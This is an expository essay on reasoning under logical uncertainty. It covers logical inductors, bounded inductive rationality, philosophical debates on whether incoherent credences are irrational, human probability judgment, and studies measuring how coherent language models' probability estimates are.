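The rule about continuous orders also deals with self-reference. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a trader should buy. Otherwise it is false and the trader should sell. If traders could switch abruptly at 50 cents, no price would be stable. A trader that must switch gradually from buying to selling does neither at some price along the way, and the market can settle there.

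### What follows from resisting traders

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted in a reasoner uncertain about mathematics. They designed logical inductors with only two of these in mind, being computable and resisting efficient bettors, and proved that ten of the others follow.

One result is that the price of every sentence converges. Suppose the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high. It would make at least 20 cents per round, never risk more than 40 cents, and exploit the market. The limit of one share is essential. A trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would also profit on each round, but its possible losses would have no limit. (The full proof replaces the two thresholds with sliding scales.)

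The limiting prices are also coherent. Every theorem has a limiting price of 1, and the prices together form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. If they didn't, a trader could wait until the prices had nearly settled and then bet on the same inconsistency every day.

Demski's method has this property too. The main advance of logical induction is that many credences become sensible long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "on input *n*, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Running the program proves each $\phi_n$, but perhaps not until day $2^n$. In a logical inductor,

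$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\phi_n) = 1.$$

The price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* therefore approaches $1 as *n* grows, although proving the 30th sentence would take until about day one billion. The argument uses a trader that buys $\phi_n$ whenever it costs less than 99 cents on day *n*, waits until $\phi_n$ is proved, collects $1 and starts again. If such low prices kept appearing, the trader would make at least a cent each time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to start believing the new ones.

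The theorem holds for any sequence of provable sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long their proofs are. A related theorem covers sentences whose truth is hard to predict individually. For large *n*, the day-*n* prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" on input *n* sum to nearly 1, even if nobody can say which is right. Similarly, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually sum to nearly 3.

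For digits of π that are too far out to calculate, the market's prices come to match how often each numeral appears. If no efficient method can pick out the 7s better than chance, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense. Suppose the market keeps pricing a sequence of sentences at around 80 cents. If the share of these sentences that are true settles, it settles at around 80%, but it may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with sentences grouped into blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where one unpredictable digit of π makes a whole block true or false. The right price for each new block is 50 cents, but after a true block of a billion sentences, nearly all the sentences priced at 50 cents have been true. A later false block can swing the record the other way, so a reasoner that prices every block sensibly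 can still look badly calibrated on most days.

The prices also become coherent over time, in the sense that Reason and colleagues study. Today's price for a sentence approaches the market's current expected value for that sentence's later price.

Unlike the credences that Hutter and colleagues defined, a logical inductor's credences can approach certainty on every case of a general claim without approaching certainty on the claim itself. In the example of the slow program, the market price of each individual case approaches $1. But the general claim, that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, has no proof, and the limiting price of an unprovable sentence is always below $1. If the price did approach $1, a trader could keep selling shares as it rose, risking less and less on each share while its possible gains grew without limit.

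### Why a logical inductor is impractical

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues write that one can take a logical inductor, "completely ruin its beliefs on the 23rd day", and still have a logical inductor. The same is true of any finite number of days. A reasoner could therefore be a logical inductor and still be incoherent to any degree today.

Their particular algorithm limits how long some mistakes can last, but the limit is very weak. The combined trader gains less than $1 in total, and the other traders cost it at most $2, so the *k*th trader can contribute at most $3. A trader that never loses has a total weight of 2^(−*k*) across all its budgets, so it can gain at most $3 × 2^*k*. Suppose the *k*th trader sells a sentence and its negation when they are overpriced. It gains 20 cents on each day when both cost 60 cents, so there can be at most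 15 × 2^*k* such days after it joins the market. If this trader is first in the list, the limit is 30 days. If it is 100th, the limit is about 2 × 10^31 days. A designer can put a few preferred traders at the top of the list, but almost all the others have to be far down.

No program can calculate, for every sentence and margin, a day after which the sentence's price would always be within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. Such a program would let us decide whether any sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, which no program can do. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin where the price was still too low after the calculated day, which would show that the sentence is not a theorem. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the limiting price of a sentence with no proof is below $1.

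The algorithm is also extremely slow. It finds prices by brute force, and if the traders place orders on 50 sentences, there are about 10^100 ways to price them to the nearest cent. To limit the traders' losses, it must also find the world where they lose the most, among those consistent with the theorems proved so far, which is a satisfiability problem. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds" and call their algorithm "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account of how to manage logical uncertainty".

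A logical inductor has to be slower than the traders it resists, so a cleverer search can only partly reduce the computation it needs. Suppose the inductor could calculate its prices in polynomial time. A trader could then do the same calculation for the sentence "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 50 cents". It would place a fixed order to buy if the price was going to be below 50 cents, and a fixed order to sell otherwise. The rules allow this because a fixed order is continuous. The trader would make at least 50 cents each time, and it would exploit the market by betting on one such sentence at a time.

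A designer can choose weaker traders, such as those limited to time proportional to *n*², and get what Garrabrant and colleagues call "'dumber' inductors with better runtimes". The faster inductor would fail to learn some patterns that polynomial-time traders can find. We don't know how much worse it would do on ordinary problems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for different tasks.

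*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) describes a similar contest between prices and traders in an ordinary asset market. For any trading program that always gives an exact answer, Svozil constructs a sequence of prices that makes every bet lose. For example, if the program buys one share, then bets against one share, then does nothing, the prices are 100, 90, 99 and 108.9, and the program loses 10 on the first bet and 9 on the second. But a trader that can run the program generating the prices can profit at every step. In both kinds of market, the outcome depends on which side can calculate what the other will do.

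People can't easily see why a logical inductor's prices change. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the updating mechanism as "not very transparent". Users also can't direct the inductor to concentrate on one question.

That matters when a reasoner has to make a decision. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) considers a program that can read another program's code and must choose whether to cooperate with it. The program may have to choose before it can prove what the other will do, and Levine suggests using logical induction to form a credence in the meantime. But the program needs a credence in only one claim, and a logical inductor would use most of its computation on other claims.

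### Judging only the available options

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids much of this work by leaving out credences. Its agent faces a series of decisions. In each one, it chooses from a finite list of options, estimates the reward it will get (between 0 and 1), and then sees the actual reward. It doesn't have to evaluate any other claims.

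The agent learns from hypotheses, which are rules that recommend an option and promise a reward. The theory requires two things of the agent. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good evidence against it. To get this evidence, the agent has to follow the hypothesis's recommendations on some set *M* of occasions. If $h_t$ is the promise at time *t* and $r_t$ the reward, then the hypothesis's record,

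$$\sum_{t \in M} (r_t - h_t),$$

must fall without limit over the times when the agent rejects it.

Suppose one option pays $x_t$ for certain, and the other pays the value of a very late binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit, which may be impossible in practice. Oesterheld and colleagues show how their agent learns to choose sensibly without doing so. Following the hypothesis "take the certain payment and expect $x_t$" always yields the predicted reward, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's reward estimates must eventually be at least $x_t$. If the digits are unpredictable, following the hypothesis "take the digit and expect 0.49" yields 0.5 on average. Over time the rewards exceed the predictions, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same argument works for 0.499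 and any other number below 0.5.

In the limit, the agent's estimates are therefore at least the larger of 0.5 and $x_t$, and its average reward must be at least as high as its average estimate. It can earn that much only by taking the digit when $x_t$ is below 0.5 and the certain payment when $x_t$ is above 0.5, with increasingly rare exceptions. The agent eventually acts as if it had a credence of 0.5 in each digit, without having to assign probabilities to sentences about π.

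The theory also handles decisions whose rewards depend on the agent's own choice. For example, one option might give a reward of 0.5 for certain, while the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice in advance, and that knowledge would always give it a reason to choose differently. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns that it gets 0 whenever it chooses the second option, so it nearly always chooses the first. It must still test a hypothesis that keeps predicting a reward of 1 for the second option, but the tests can be rare enough that the average reward lost to them approaches zero.

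If some option always guarantees a reward of at least *l*, the agent's average reward in the long run is at least *l*. A bookmaker therefore can't keep the agent's average reward below what the agent could get for certain, so the agent avoids Dutch books in the limit.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes both theories as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that market prices leave no easy profits. In logical induction, the market produces a credence for every sentence, while in the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, the highest bidder makes the decision. The second approach seems a better use of computation for a reasoner that only has to act. But it doesn't produce a set of beliefs that someone could consult about a new question, and its agent learns to maximize only the immediate reward.

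It also gives no guarantee about a single decision. Oesterheld and colleagues say a theory of the right odds for a particular bet on Goldbach's conjecture "cannot exist". Their agent has to learn from repeated decisions, and like a logical inductor, it can make any finite number of mistakes first.

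## Is it irrational for a limited reasoner to be incoherent?

A logical inductor's credences can be incoherent on any given day, and so can a person's. Philosophers disagree about whether this is irrational when the reasoner lacks the time to find the incoherence.

### Truths nobody has worked out

Suppose someone has a few seconds to judge whether 8,051 is prime, and sees that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. About two in five numbers of this size that pass the same check are prime, so a credence of 0.4 seems sensible. But 8,051 = 83 × 97, so it isn't prime in any possible world, and the only coherent credence is 0.

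Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because coherence requires certainty even in theorems that nobody has proved yet. *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of the philosopher Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, asks whether a credence of 0.5 in an unproved theorem is really irrational. Bayesians, who treat coherence as a requirement of rationality, usually reply that they are describing an ideal thinker. The review points out that this leaves open which credences would be rational for an actual person.

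Ian Hacking offered a weaker standard in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He replaced logical possibility with personal possibility, under which a claim is possible for anyone who doesn't know it to be false. A claim can therefore be possible for someone who knows premises that rule it out but hasn't drawn the conclusion. For someone who hasn't found the factors of 8,051, it is still possible that the number is prime, and they can give that a probability of 0.4. Once they multiply 83 by 97, they must lower the probability to 0.

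This fits the way people learn mathematics, but it rules out very little. Before someone does the multiplication, a credence of 0.99 that 8,051 is prime is as acceptable as one of 0.4. People can also escape criticism by not thinking. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that George Eliot wrote more than six novels and 0.5 that she wrote more than five does nothing wrong until they notice that the first claim implies the second. We would like to say that they ought to have noticed, but we can't if the standard depends on what they have actually worked out.

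### Fewer sentences

In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), the philosopher Haim Gaifman argued for requiring coherence only over a finite set of sentences, which can change with the context. Suppose the set contains "8,051 is prime" and "83 divides 8,051", and the person treats them as incompatible. Credences of 0.4 and 0.01 are then allowed, but credences of 0.4 and 0.7, which sum to more than 1, are not, even if the person hasn't added them up. The multiplication 83 × 97 = 8,051 is outside the set, so it doesn't constrain either credence.

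Even a finite set of claims can be unmanageable. Checking whether credences in claims and their compounds are coherent is NP-complete, so it can be infeasible for a few hundred claims. The set therefore has to be small or well structured. Someone also has to choose it, and a person's credences in different contexts may conflict.

Abram Demski, who devised the method of building random theories of arithmetic, considers a more radical restriction in *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, which is that perhaps rational agents don't need beliefs over expressive logics at all. The argument starts from the fact that any computable reasoner about arithmetic must give weight to logically impossible worlds. If it then treats each new proof as evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, other people can manipulate it by choosing which proofs to show it.

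For example, suppose the reasoner has a credence of 0.5 in A and, independently, 0.5 in B, which happens to be a theorem. Someone shows it a proof of "if A, then B", which holds because B is true whether or not A is. The proof rules out the worlds where A is true and B is false. Those worlds had a quarter of the probability, so the credence in A falls to 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. Five such proofs, each with a new theorem in place of B, bring it down to 1/33. Proofs of "if not A, then C" would push it back up. Each step correctly updates on a true statement, even though none of the proofs has anything to do with A.

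A logical inductor avoids endless manipulation because its prices converge, but it doesn't revise them by Bayes' rule. Demski argues that an agent that foresees such departures from Bayes' rule will expect them to hurt its performance and will want to rewrite itself. These problems come from using a model whose consequences the agent can never finish computing, so it might do better with models that it can finish computing.

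Demski doesn't accept this conclusion. An agent with computable models would probably run a few of them while searching for better ones, and adding a new model isn't a Bayesian update either. Logic also gives an agent a way to reason about its own reasoning. The point about new models seems right, since only an agent that never changes its set of models is sure to avoid the problem, and such an agent can never add a model it left out.

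### Bookmakers who can't do the sums

The betting argument for coherence assumes a bookmaker who can find every Dutch book. Someone who can't factor a particular 600-digit product of two large primes might have a credence of 0.25 that the smaller prime ends in 7, because large primes can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9. This is incoherent, but a bookmaker who also can't factor the number doesn't know whether to buy or sell the bet.

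We can restrict the argument to bookmakers who know only the contradictions that the reasoner has already found. The restricted argument still shows that credences should lie between 0 and 1, and that a claim should have credence 1 once the reasoner has found a contradiction in its negation. It also shows that if the reasoner has found two claims to be incompatible, its credence that one or the other is true should equal the sum of its credences in each. This standard is close to Hacking's and just as permissive.

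Some mathematical bets may also never pay out, because the claims may never be settled. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.3 in Goldbach's conjecture and 0.3 in its negation. A bookmaker can buy both tickets for 60 cents, but may wait forever for the dollar. If both credences are 0.6 instead, the Dutch book still works, because the bookmaker sells both tickets for $1.20 up front and never owes more than a dollar. So when bets can stay open forever, the argument rules out credences that sum to more than 1, but not credences that sum to less than 1.

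One reply is that a reasoner can lose money by accident, without anyone understanding the Dutch book. A firm might value the same building at $60,000 in one department and $40,000 in another, buy it through the first and sell it through the second. But it could also happen to buy through the second and sell through the first, and make a sure gain. Losses accumulate when other people choose which side of each trade to take, and to do this each of them only needs to recognize one bad price, not the whole Dutch book.

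Another reply is that a stronger opponent may turn up. Whoever made the 600-digit number by multiplying two primes already knows its factors, and so doesn't even need a faster computer. But losing to this person is much like losing to someone who has seen the cards, which can happen to a coherent reasoner too. The risk of such a loss is a weak reason to call 0.25 irrational, though it does justify not betting with strangers about factors.

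If the bookmaker has limited computation, the betting argument still applies to simple inconsistencies, such as assigning 0.6 to both a claim and its negation, because almost anyone can exploit them. It mostly stops applying to inconsistencies that take years of computation to find. A reasoner can't guarantee much more than avoiding the ones that are easy to find. A logical inductor, for example, has to use more computation than the traders it resists, so this method doesn't protect a reasoner from traders with as much computation as it has.

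Roush, in *Coherence, Truthfulness, and Efficiency in Communication*, gives a reason for coherence that doesn't involve betting. Listeners learn only a few of a speaker's beliefs and infer the rest by assuming that the speaker is consistent. Suppose someone tells you that a lecturer was prompt, then writes a reference saying that the lecturer has never been on time. If they believed both, they didn't lie, but they misled you about what they believed and what they would do. Roush concludes that speakers should follow the logic their listeners expect, teach them a different one, or warn them. Few listeners expect anyone to believe every theorem, so this obligation mainly covers obvious consequences, the same ones people may ignore under Hacking's standard.

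### Is closer better?

A person who can't become coherent might still become less incoherent, and Staffel and Glauber De Bona argue that this is an improvement. They proved that someone who moves straight toward the nearest coherent credences, and stops anywhere along the way, becomes more accurate in every possible world. They also showed that some ways of approaching coherence both improve accuracy and reduce losses from Dutch books.

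How a reasoner removes an inconsistency matters, because removing one can make the whole set of credences worse. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that the home team will win a football match, 0.5 that it won't, 0.4 in a draw and 0.4 in an away win. The credences in the three possible results sum to 1.3, so the person lowers the credence in a home win to 0.2 to make them sum to 1. But the credences that the home team will win and that it won't now sum to only 0.7. A bettor who buys half of a $1 ticket on each at these prices pays 35 cents and collects 50 cents whatever the result.

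| Credences | Home win | No home win | Draw | Away win | Arbitrage profit | Brier total if home team wins | Brier total if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.820 | 1.020 |
| After fixing one clash | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.210 | 0.810 |
| Halfway to the nearest coherent set | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.793 | 0.993 |
| Nearest coherent set | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.784 | 0.984 |

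The single repair raises the arbitrage profit by half. Moving all four credences together to the nearest coherent set (measured by squared distance in the table) lowers the profit, and also lowers the Brier score whatever the result. A reasoner that runs out of time halfway through this move still gets three quarters of the guaranteed gain in accuracy, 0.027 out of 0.036. But it has to know which direction to move its credences, and finding the nearest coherent set is hard when there are many claims.

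Moving to the nearest coherent credences can lead to worse decisions, even when the move has guaranteed benefits. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, considers someone who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of heads but has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. The person must choose between a safe bet that pays 3 for heads and 4 for tails, and a risky bet that loses 1 for heads and pays 6 for tails. With a credence of 0.2 in heads, the person picks the risky bet, which is worth 4.6 on average. Changing that credence to 0.5 leads them to pick the safe bet, which is worth only 3.8.

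Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 cuts the arbitrage profit from 0.3 to 0, but so would raising the credence in tails to 0.8, which the evidence supports. Konek concludes that resistance to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. A modified version of the idea of approximate coherence still holds. If the measures of accuracy and guidance are similar enough, some way of approaching coherence is sure to improve both.

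Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects to judging who is more rational by who is closer to coherence. In the paper's example, two people have incoherent credences about a coin's bias, and one is closer to coherence. They toss the coin once and update on the result. If it lands tails, the other person becomes the closer one, which doesn't happen if it lands heads, although neither person has reasoned any worse than the other.

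This result depends on how incoherent people should update. The credences of Babic's two people sum to the wrong total, and Babic deliberately doesn't rescale them after the toss. Rescaling would make both people coherent, which would erase the fault being compared. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) note that the standard rule isn't defined for people who start out incoherent, and they extend a betting argument to find a property that any good updating plan should have. Until philosophers agree on a rule, it seems safer to use the distance to judge a set of credences at one time than to rank the people who hold them.

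### What people do

Approximate coherence is less attractive if becoming more coherent makes a reasoner less accurate elsewhere. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that people with limited resources often face this choice. One of its examples is a car buyer who always picks the cheaper car and considers safety only to break ties. The buyer's choices are consistent but silly, because a dollar's difference in price outweighs any difference in safety. A better rule is to pick the safer car when prices differ by less than $1,000, and the cheaper car otherwise. Suppose car A costs $19,000 and has four stars for safety, B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and C costs $17,800 and has one. The buyer now picks A over B and B over C for safety, but picks C over A because it is $1,200 cheaper.

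The new rule gives better choices, but the preferences it produces form a cycle. A buyer who put a dollar value on each star would be consistent and could choose at least as well. The cycle comes from saving effort, and whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how demanding the extra effort would be.

The best-known case of human incoherence is the conjunction fallacy. People read a description of a woman named Linda that matches the stereotype of a feminist, then think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, count the fallacy among the most reliable findings about human judgment, and it persists when experimenters reword the task to prevent misunderstandings.

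Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, offer an explanation in which such answers are reasonable. A person asked for a probability remembers or imagines *N* cases and counts the number *S* in which the event happens. The person then reports

$$\frac{S+\beta}{N+2\beta},$$

which is the same as adding $\beta$ imaginary cases where the event happens and $\beta$ where it doesn't. The extra cases come from a prior, an assumption about which probabilities are likely before seeing any cases, and they keep a small sample from producing an extreme answer.

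One example is a fairground game in which players throw balls at coconuts. Someone imagines a single throw that hits a coconut and knocks it off its stick. If $\beta$ is 1, this person gives probability 2/3 to a hit, 2/3 to a hit that knocks the coconut off, and 1/3 to a hit that doesn't. The last two should sum to 2/3, the probability of a hit, but they sum to 1. The raw proportions would be 1, 1 and 0, which are coherent but far too confident for one imagined throw. If all underlying probabilities are equally likely in advance, the average squared error of an estimate from one case is 1/6 for the raw proportion and 1/18 with $\beta$ set to 1.

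To explain the conjunction fallacy, Zhu and colleagues suggest that people draw fewer samples for a conjunction because each one takes more work to check. Suppose a person's underlying probabilities are 0.05 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.04 that she is a feminist bank teller. If $\beta$ is 1 and the person draws ten samples for the single claim and four for the conjunction, the average answer is 0.125 for the single claim and 0.193 for the conjunction. The conjunction gets the higher answer because the prior pulls an estimate more strongly toward one half when there are fewer samples.

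They describe this as giving up coherence for accuracy, and add that a person who draws fresh samples for each question can hardly be coherent anyway. But they acknowledge that a different prior would hedge without causing incoherence on average. In the coconut game, one could add a single imaginary throw for each of three outcomes: a miss, a hit that knocks the coconut off and a hit that doesn't. After the same imagined throw, the two kinds of hit have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, so a hit has 3/4. This is no harder to calculate. Zhu and colleagues suspect that people don't do it because real events are rarely divided neatly into simple and compound ones. The incoherence therefore comes from using the same hedge for every question, not from the hedging that improves accuracy.

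It isn't settled whether people reason this way. Zhu and colleagues asked 84 people for the chances of weather such as "cold and rainy". Their model fitted the average answers of 52 participants better than a rival model in which people simply misremember some cases. But the rival fitted the full spread of answers better when both models could use larger samples.

In a later study, 1,451 Americans each made 78 judgments about which states Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win in 2020. Imannezhad and colleagues report that a model based on quantum probability, in which judging one event changes the state of mind used to judge the next, predicted the answers better than the Bayesian sampler did. Some people's credences in a claim and its negation didn't sum to one, which the sampler can't easily explain because its hedges for the two cancel out on average.

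People who are more coherent tend to be more accurate, at least about cards. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, asked 45 novices who had never played poker, 37 occasional players and 186 experts how often various three-card combinations would occur in 1,000 deals. Each set of questions covered three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, so coherent answers had to total 1,000. Because perfectly accurate answers are always coherent, the researchers compared coherence on one set of questions with accuracy on another. Of the 30 comparisons in each group, 25 showed a significant positive link for novices, 16 for occasional players and 27 for experts, and none showed a negative one.

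Earlier studies of doctors and economists had found no clear link between coherence and accuracy, but these researchers calculate that the link would often have been too weak to detect. They explain it by the number of samples a person draws, since someone who imagines more cases gives answers that are both more accurate and more coherent. If so, coherence is a sign that someone has thought harder, and forcing hasty answers to add up wouldn't have the same effect as more thought.

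### Approximation is hard too

Models like the Bayesian sampler encourage the view that people are rational because their minds approximate ideal Bayesian reasoning. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, considers this view mistaken on any reasonable understanding of approximation. In the Linda example, the answer of 0.193 is nearly five times the underlying probability of 0.04, so it is hard to call it a close approximation.

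A deeper objection is that even approximate Bayesian calculation is intractable in general, as Dagum and Luby's theorem implies. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij make this point in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, replying to psychologists, who often answer proofs that exact calculation is intractable by saying that the brain only approximates it. The Bayesian sampler assumes that people can imagine cases that match the evidence as easily as any others. When the evidence is rare, producing such cases may take most of the computation, and the formula describes only what happens afterwards.

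People make quick judgments, so the problems they solve must be easier than the general one. Researchers know what makes exact calculation easier, mainly low treewidth and few possible values for each variable, but they know less about what makes approximation fast, according to Kwisthout (2016) in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*. A reasoner that tolerates some incoherence therefore still needs problems with a helpful structure, or it may be slow and inaccurate too.

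## How incoherent are the probability judgments of language models?

A language model will give a probability for almost any claim stated in words. This makes it far more expressive than a probabilistic circuit, but it has no stored joint distribution to keep its answers consistent. It computes each answer from the text in its context, so a user who asks about a claim in one chat and its negation in another may get probabilities that don't sum to 1.

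How incoherent the probabilities are depends on the model and on how people ask for them. In tests from 2026, the best models' answers departed from coherence by a percentage point or two on average, while the worst model's departed by about 20.

### The first tests

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four early models about 24 pairs of events, such as cold and rainy weather on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that always equal zero for a coherent reasoner. Two of these sums are

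$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B), \qquad P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

The models made the same errors as people. Sums with as many plus terms as minus terms, like the first, stayed close to zero. Sums with an extra plus term, like the second, were too high, and two extra plus terms roughly doubled the error. The Bayesian sampler predicts this, because its hedges cancel in the first sum and one is left over in the second. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would show the most extreme form of this pattern. Larger models' sums were closer to zero, but no model was fully coherent.

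*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten such checks to eight models' forecasts of real events. It also measured incoherence by a bettor's guaranteed profit, but its bettor trades in a market where the same error loses the forecaster more money near 0 or 1. For example, credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as do credences of 0.89 and 0.01, but the second pair is more than five times as incoherent by this measure. Models with more consistent forecasts also had better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities, but weak for other checks.

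Newer models rarely make the best-known mistake, which is rating a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts. Five models in *OptimismBench* (2026) did so in 0% to 10% of cases. But on questions where a rising "dose" should move the probability steadily in one direction, the same models reversed the order 28% to 33% of the time. A good result on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of coherence on other kinds.

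### Fourteen questions about one stock

To avoid gaps of this kind, Andrews and Sarkar asked about every claim that a small set of outcomes allows. The overpriced stock range described earlier came from their data. They picked 100 combinations of a stock and a date in late 2025, showed the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, and divided the next day's return into four ranges. Those ranges can form 14 claims, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. They asked each question in a fresh session, as if 14 different users had asked.

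Across 15 models, the average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. An average of 0.199 means that at least one answer in a typical set of 14 would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so it doesn't explain even the 0.002.

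The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, where always answering 50% would score 0.25. Some models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would help their accuracy. The rankings by coherence and accuracy agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. Stock returns are mostly unpredictable, so a Brier score depends heavily on luck, while a coherence score doesn't involve outcomes.

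This also lets us grade forecasts long before their outcomes are known. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single trading day two, five or ten years away, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, three to four times as high as for the next day.

They used the same model to find out what makes incoherence worse. One cause is that the questions are logically connected. Adding questions that each involve two stocks, such as whether both will fall sharply, raised the arbitrage profit by 0.0024. Adding claims can never lower this profit, so they also compared lists of equal length. Lists whose claims added up to one another gave a profit 0.001 higher than lists of loosely related claims about two stocks, and 0.002 higher for claims about two days.

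Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the user, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%". Most of these notes increased incoherence, the worst about tenfold. In one of the worst, the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70%. The note accompanied every question, and a model that moves all its answers toward 70% can't stay coherent, because a claim and its negation can't both be that likely.

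Adding relevant information to the prompt sometimes made the model less coherent too. This happened with a news headline about the company and with instructions for estimating the probabilities from past returns. Giving the model the past frequencies directly made it more coherent.

Averaging several answers to the same question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five attempts. But when the model got all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence shrank to about the size of rounding errors. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently make its answers fit together when it answers the questions together, though Andrews and Sarkar didn't run this test on the less coherent models.

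### Two routes to one answer

The stock questions can all be answered from a single table of four probabilities. Many practical questions depend on something hidden that the reasoner must first infer. Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory will close. From the paper's record, a model gives a probability of 0.6 that the paper is careful. It gives the closure a probability of 0.7 if the paper is careful and 0.2 if it is careless. By the law of total probability, its credence in the closure should then be

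$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.50.$$

If the model answers 0.60 when someone asks about the closure directly, it is incoherent, even though each number looks reasonable alone.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this test on seven current models, asking for each number in a separate call. Some problems stated every relevant probability, while others gave only descriptions, such as "most sources are careful". The hardest involved a claim with several linked parts, all of which had to be true for the claim to be true.

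Potash measured the gap between the two routes in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. The gap in the factory example is 0.41. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A gap might come from an unlucky choice of words, so Potash put some of the questions in three wordings. If the gaps for one problem are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average zero and the model is merely unstable. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the model has a persistent inconsistency of about 0.3. Let $\bar r_i$ be the average gap for problem *i* over the three wordings, and $\sigma^2$ the typical variance between wordings. The persistent part is

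$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}},$$

or zero if the quantity under the root is negative. The subtraction removes the noise that is still present in an average of three.

| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent part | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
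| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The top two models have average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Gemini and GLM have equal average gaps, but GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so asking several times and averaging should help. Gemini's scatter around values other than zero, and averaging would not remove those offsets. DeepSeek was almost exact on most problems and far off on a few. Its persistent part exceeds its average gap because the persistent part gives large errors extra weight.

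These estimates are rough because they rest on 83 comparisons per model. The persistent part is clearly above zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. For Opus, the data are compatible with anything from 0 to 0.14.

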